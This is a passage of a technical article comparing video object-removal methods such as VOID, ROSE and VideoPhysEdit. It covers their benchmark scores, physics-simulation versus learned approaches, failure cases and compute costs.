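VOID does much better when the task is mainly to clean up the picture. *VOR-Bench*, from September, tested ten removers on 150 pairs of videos, drawn in equal parts from a video model, fixed cameras and 3D rendering. The researchers trained a VLM on human ratings to score the results from 1 to 5.

| Program | Removal is complete | Fill matches background | Result is plausible | Average |
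|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE | 4.27 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 4.33 |
| EffectErase | 4.19 | 4.02 | 4.59 | 4.27 |
| VOID | 4.04 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.22 |
| Casper (Generative Omnimatte) | 4.03 | 4.03 | 4.38 | 4.15 |

Fifteen people also rated all 1,500 videos and ranked the same three programs highest, in the same order. The gaps are small, and ROSE had some advantage because nearly a third of the clips come from its own rendered test set. The comparison with Casper, whose weights VOID started from, is more informative. VOID scored 0.19 higher for plausibility and almost the same on the other two criteria, so its training on falls and collisions didn't make it worse at ordinary removals.

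*VOR-Bench* includes physical laws in its plausibility criterion, and a video loses marks if a stationary object starts to move. But the scorer receives only the original and edited videos, and no part of the score measures where an object should have gone. The rendered clips cover transparent objects, shadows and reflections. A removal model can therefore do well on this test, as ROSE does, without predicting any new motion. Yue and colleagues say that another 2026 benchmark, on physics-aware instance removal, also focuses on shadows and reflections.

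*BeyondMasks*, published in August, includes some of the harder effects. One category, with 37 of the 180 videos, covers traces left by an object's motion or contact, such as ripples, dust trails, footprints and displaced objects. Gemini 3.1 scored how well each method removed the effects, from 1 (still clearly visible) to 5 (gone). The six best methods averaged 2.14 on this category, compared with 2.52 on shadows and 2.45 on reflections. Only steam scored lower, at 2.03.

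VOID isn't among the ten methods in the main table of *BeyondMasks*, so these scores describe other methods. They also show that shadows are far from solved. EffectErase had the best overall score for side effects, at only 3.16. A video can belong to several categories, so some of the difficulty with footprints may come from shadows in the same clips.

Newer removers still learn mostly from the older kind of pair. In *UniVOE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call their editor interaction-aware, but by interactions they mainly mean shadows, reflections, footprints and contact cues. They first trained the remover to fill object-shaped holes in more than 63,000 ordinary videos, then trained it on 68,000 pairs filtered from earlier collections, including those of ROSE and EffectErase, which keep the other objects' motion unchanged. They then used the remover to produce 69,000 new pairs for training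 a second model that inserts objects.

UniVOE's remover can also use a still image as a guide. An image editor deletes the object from the first frame, which gives the model a clean view of the background. If the guitarist were removed this way, the edited frame would presumably show the guitar in mid-air, and nothing in the image would indicate that the guitar should fall.

### Learned prediction and explicit simulation

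VOID and VideoPhysEdit both use a physics engine and a video generator, but they use the engine at different times. Netflix's researchers ran their simulations before training, and the network has to apply what it learned from them to every new clip. VideoPhysEdit simulates each clip separately, and its generator mostly has to draw objects along paths the engine has already calculated.

| | VOID | VideoPhysEdit |
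|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Any clip, including people and moving cameras | Rigid objects on flat surfaces, with a fixed camera |
| Edits | Removal | Removal, insertion, changes of speed, mass, friction, bounciness or gravity |
| PES on 30 removals | 0.394 | 0.633 |
| Typical failure | The old motion continues | Motion goes wrong after a collision, or there is no result |
| Time for a four-second clip | Probably a few minutes | About 20 minutes |

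The simulation's greatest weakness is the narrow range of scenes it can handle. Yue and colleagues list moving cameras, uneven ground, complex shapes, and people or robots among their method's current limitations. It can't simulate a guitarist, for example, because a person isn't a rigid body and a guitar is neither a sphere nor a box. The method that beat VOID therefore can't yet handle VOID's most typical use, removing a person who is holding something.

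The reconstruction can fail even within its range. The pipeline produced no valid video for two of the 20 scenes, which account for 13 of the 129 edits, so the researchers entered the unchanged clip instead. The reconstruction errors they describe come from a bowling scene, where the program mistook separate pins for one object, and a chain of dominoes, where the blocks looked too alike to place in 3D.

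Collisions cause most of the remaining errors. The average overlap between the reconstructed motion and the filmed objects was 0.887 before the physics search, but fell to 0.678 once a single continuous simulation had to reproduce the whole clip. A small error in the position or timing of one impact changes the speed afterwards, which shifts later impacts. In a scene where several objects collide after a drop from a table, the overlap fell from 0.914 to 0.192.

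The generator also adds a few errors. In one billiards clip, the simulated path was right, but the generated video showed the existing ball leaving that path after the collision. Fast motion also caused errors, which the researchers reduced by giving the generator more frames for the fast parts and then mapping the result back to normal speed. In a clip of a car jumping a gap, this reduced the trajectory error from 497 pixels to 23.

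When simulation works, it has a clear advantage in edits whose outcome nobody can guess from the picture. *PhyCoVE* tested VideoPhysEdit, which uses simulation, on ten simple rigid-body clips. On the eight that changed an object's mass, speed or bounciness, VideoPhysEdit averaged 0.432 for counterfactual fidelity, while no general editor exceeded 0.088. On the two removals, MiniMax H3 scored 0.778 and VideoPhysEdit 0.675. Two clips prove little, but a learned model can evidently get some removals right without explicit simulation. The team also helped VideoPhysEdit by telling it which kinds of object were moving and marking any that its detector missed.

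Describing the outcome in words is easier than simulating it, but it doesn't seem to work reliably. For four edits that changed an object's physical properties or speed, Yue and colleagues added the expected motion to the general editors' instructions. Most scores hardly changed, and some dropped. Seedance 2.5's score fell from 0.205 to −0.015 on a clip of a car with more grip. This agrees with Aleph's results in April.

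Simulation is also slow. For a 96-frame clip, VideoPhysEdit takes about eight minutes for reconstruction and another eleven and a half for each edit, most of it in the video generator. It uses up to 39 GiB of graphics memory, about as much as VOID. Later edits of the same clip can reuse the reconstruction, so the method suits someone who wants to try several outcomes. For example, an editor could weaken gravity to slow a falling ball, whereas VOID has no control for speed.

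The two approaches might also work together on the simple scenes that VideoPhysEdit can reconstruct. Its simulated paths could mark the affected region in VOID's quadmask and guide the noise for VOID's second pass.
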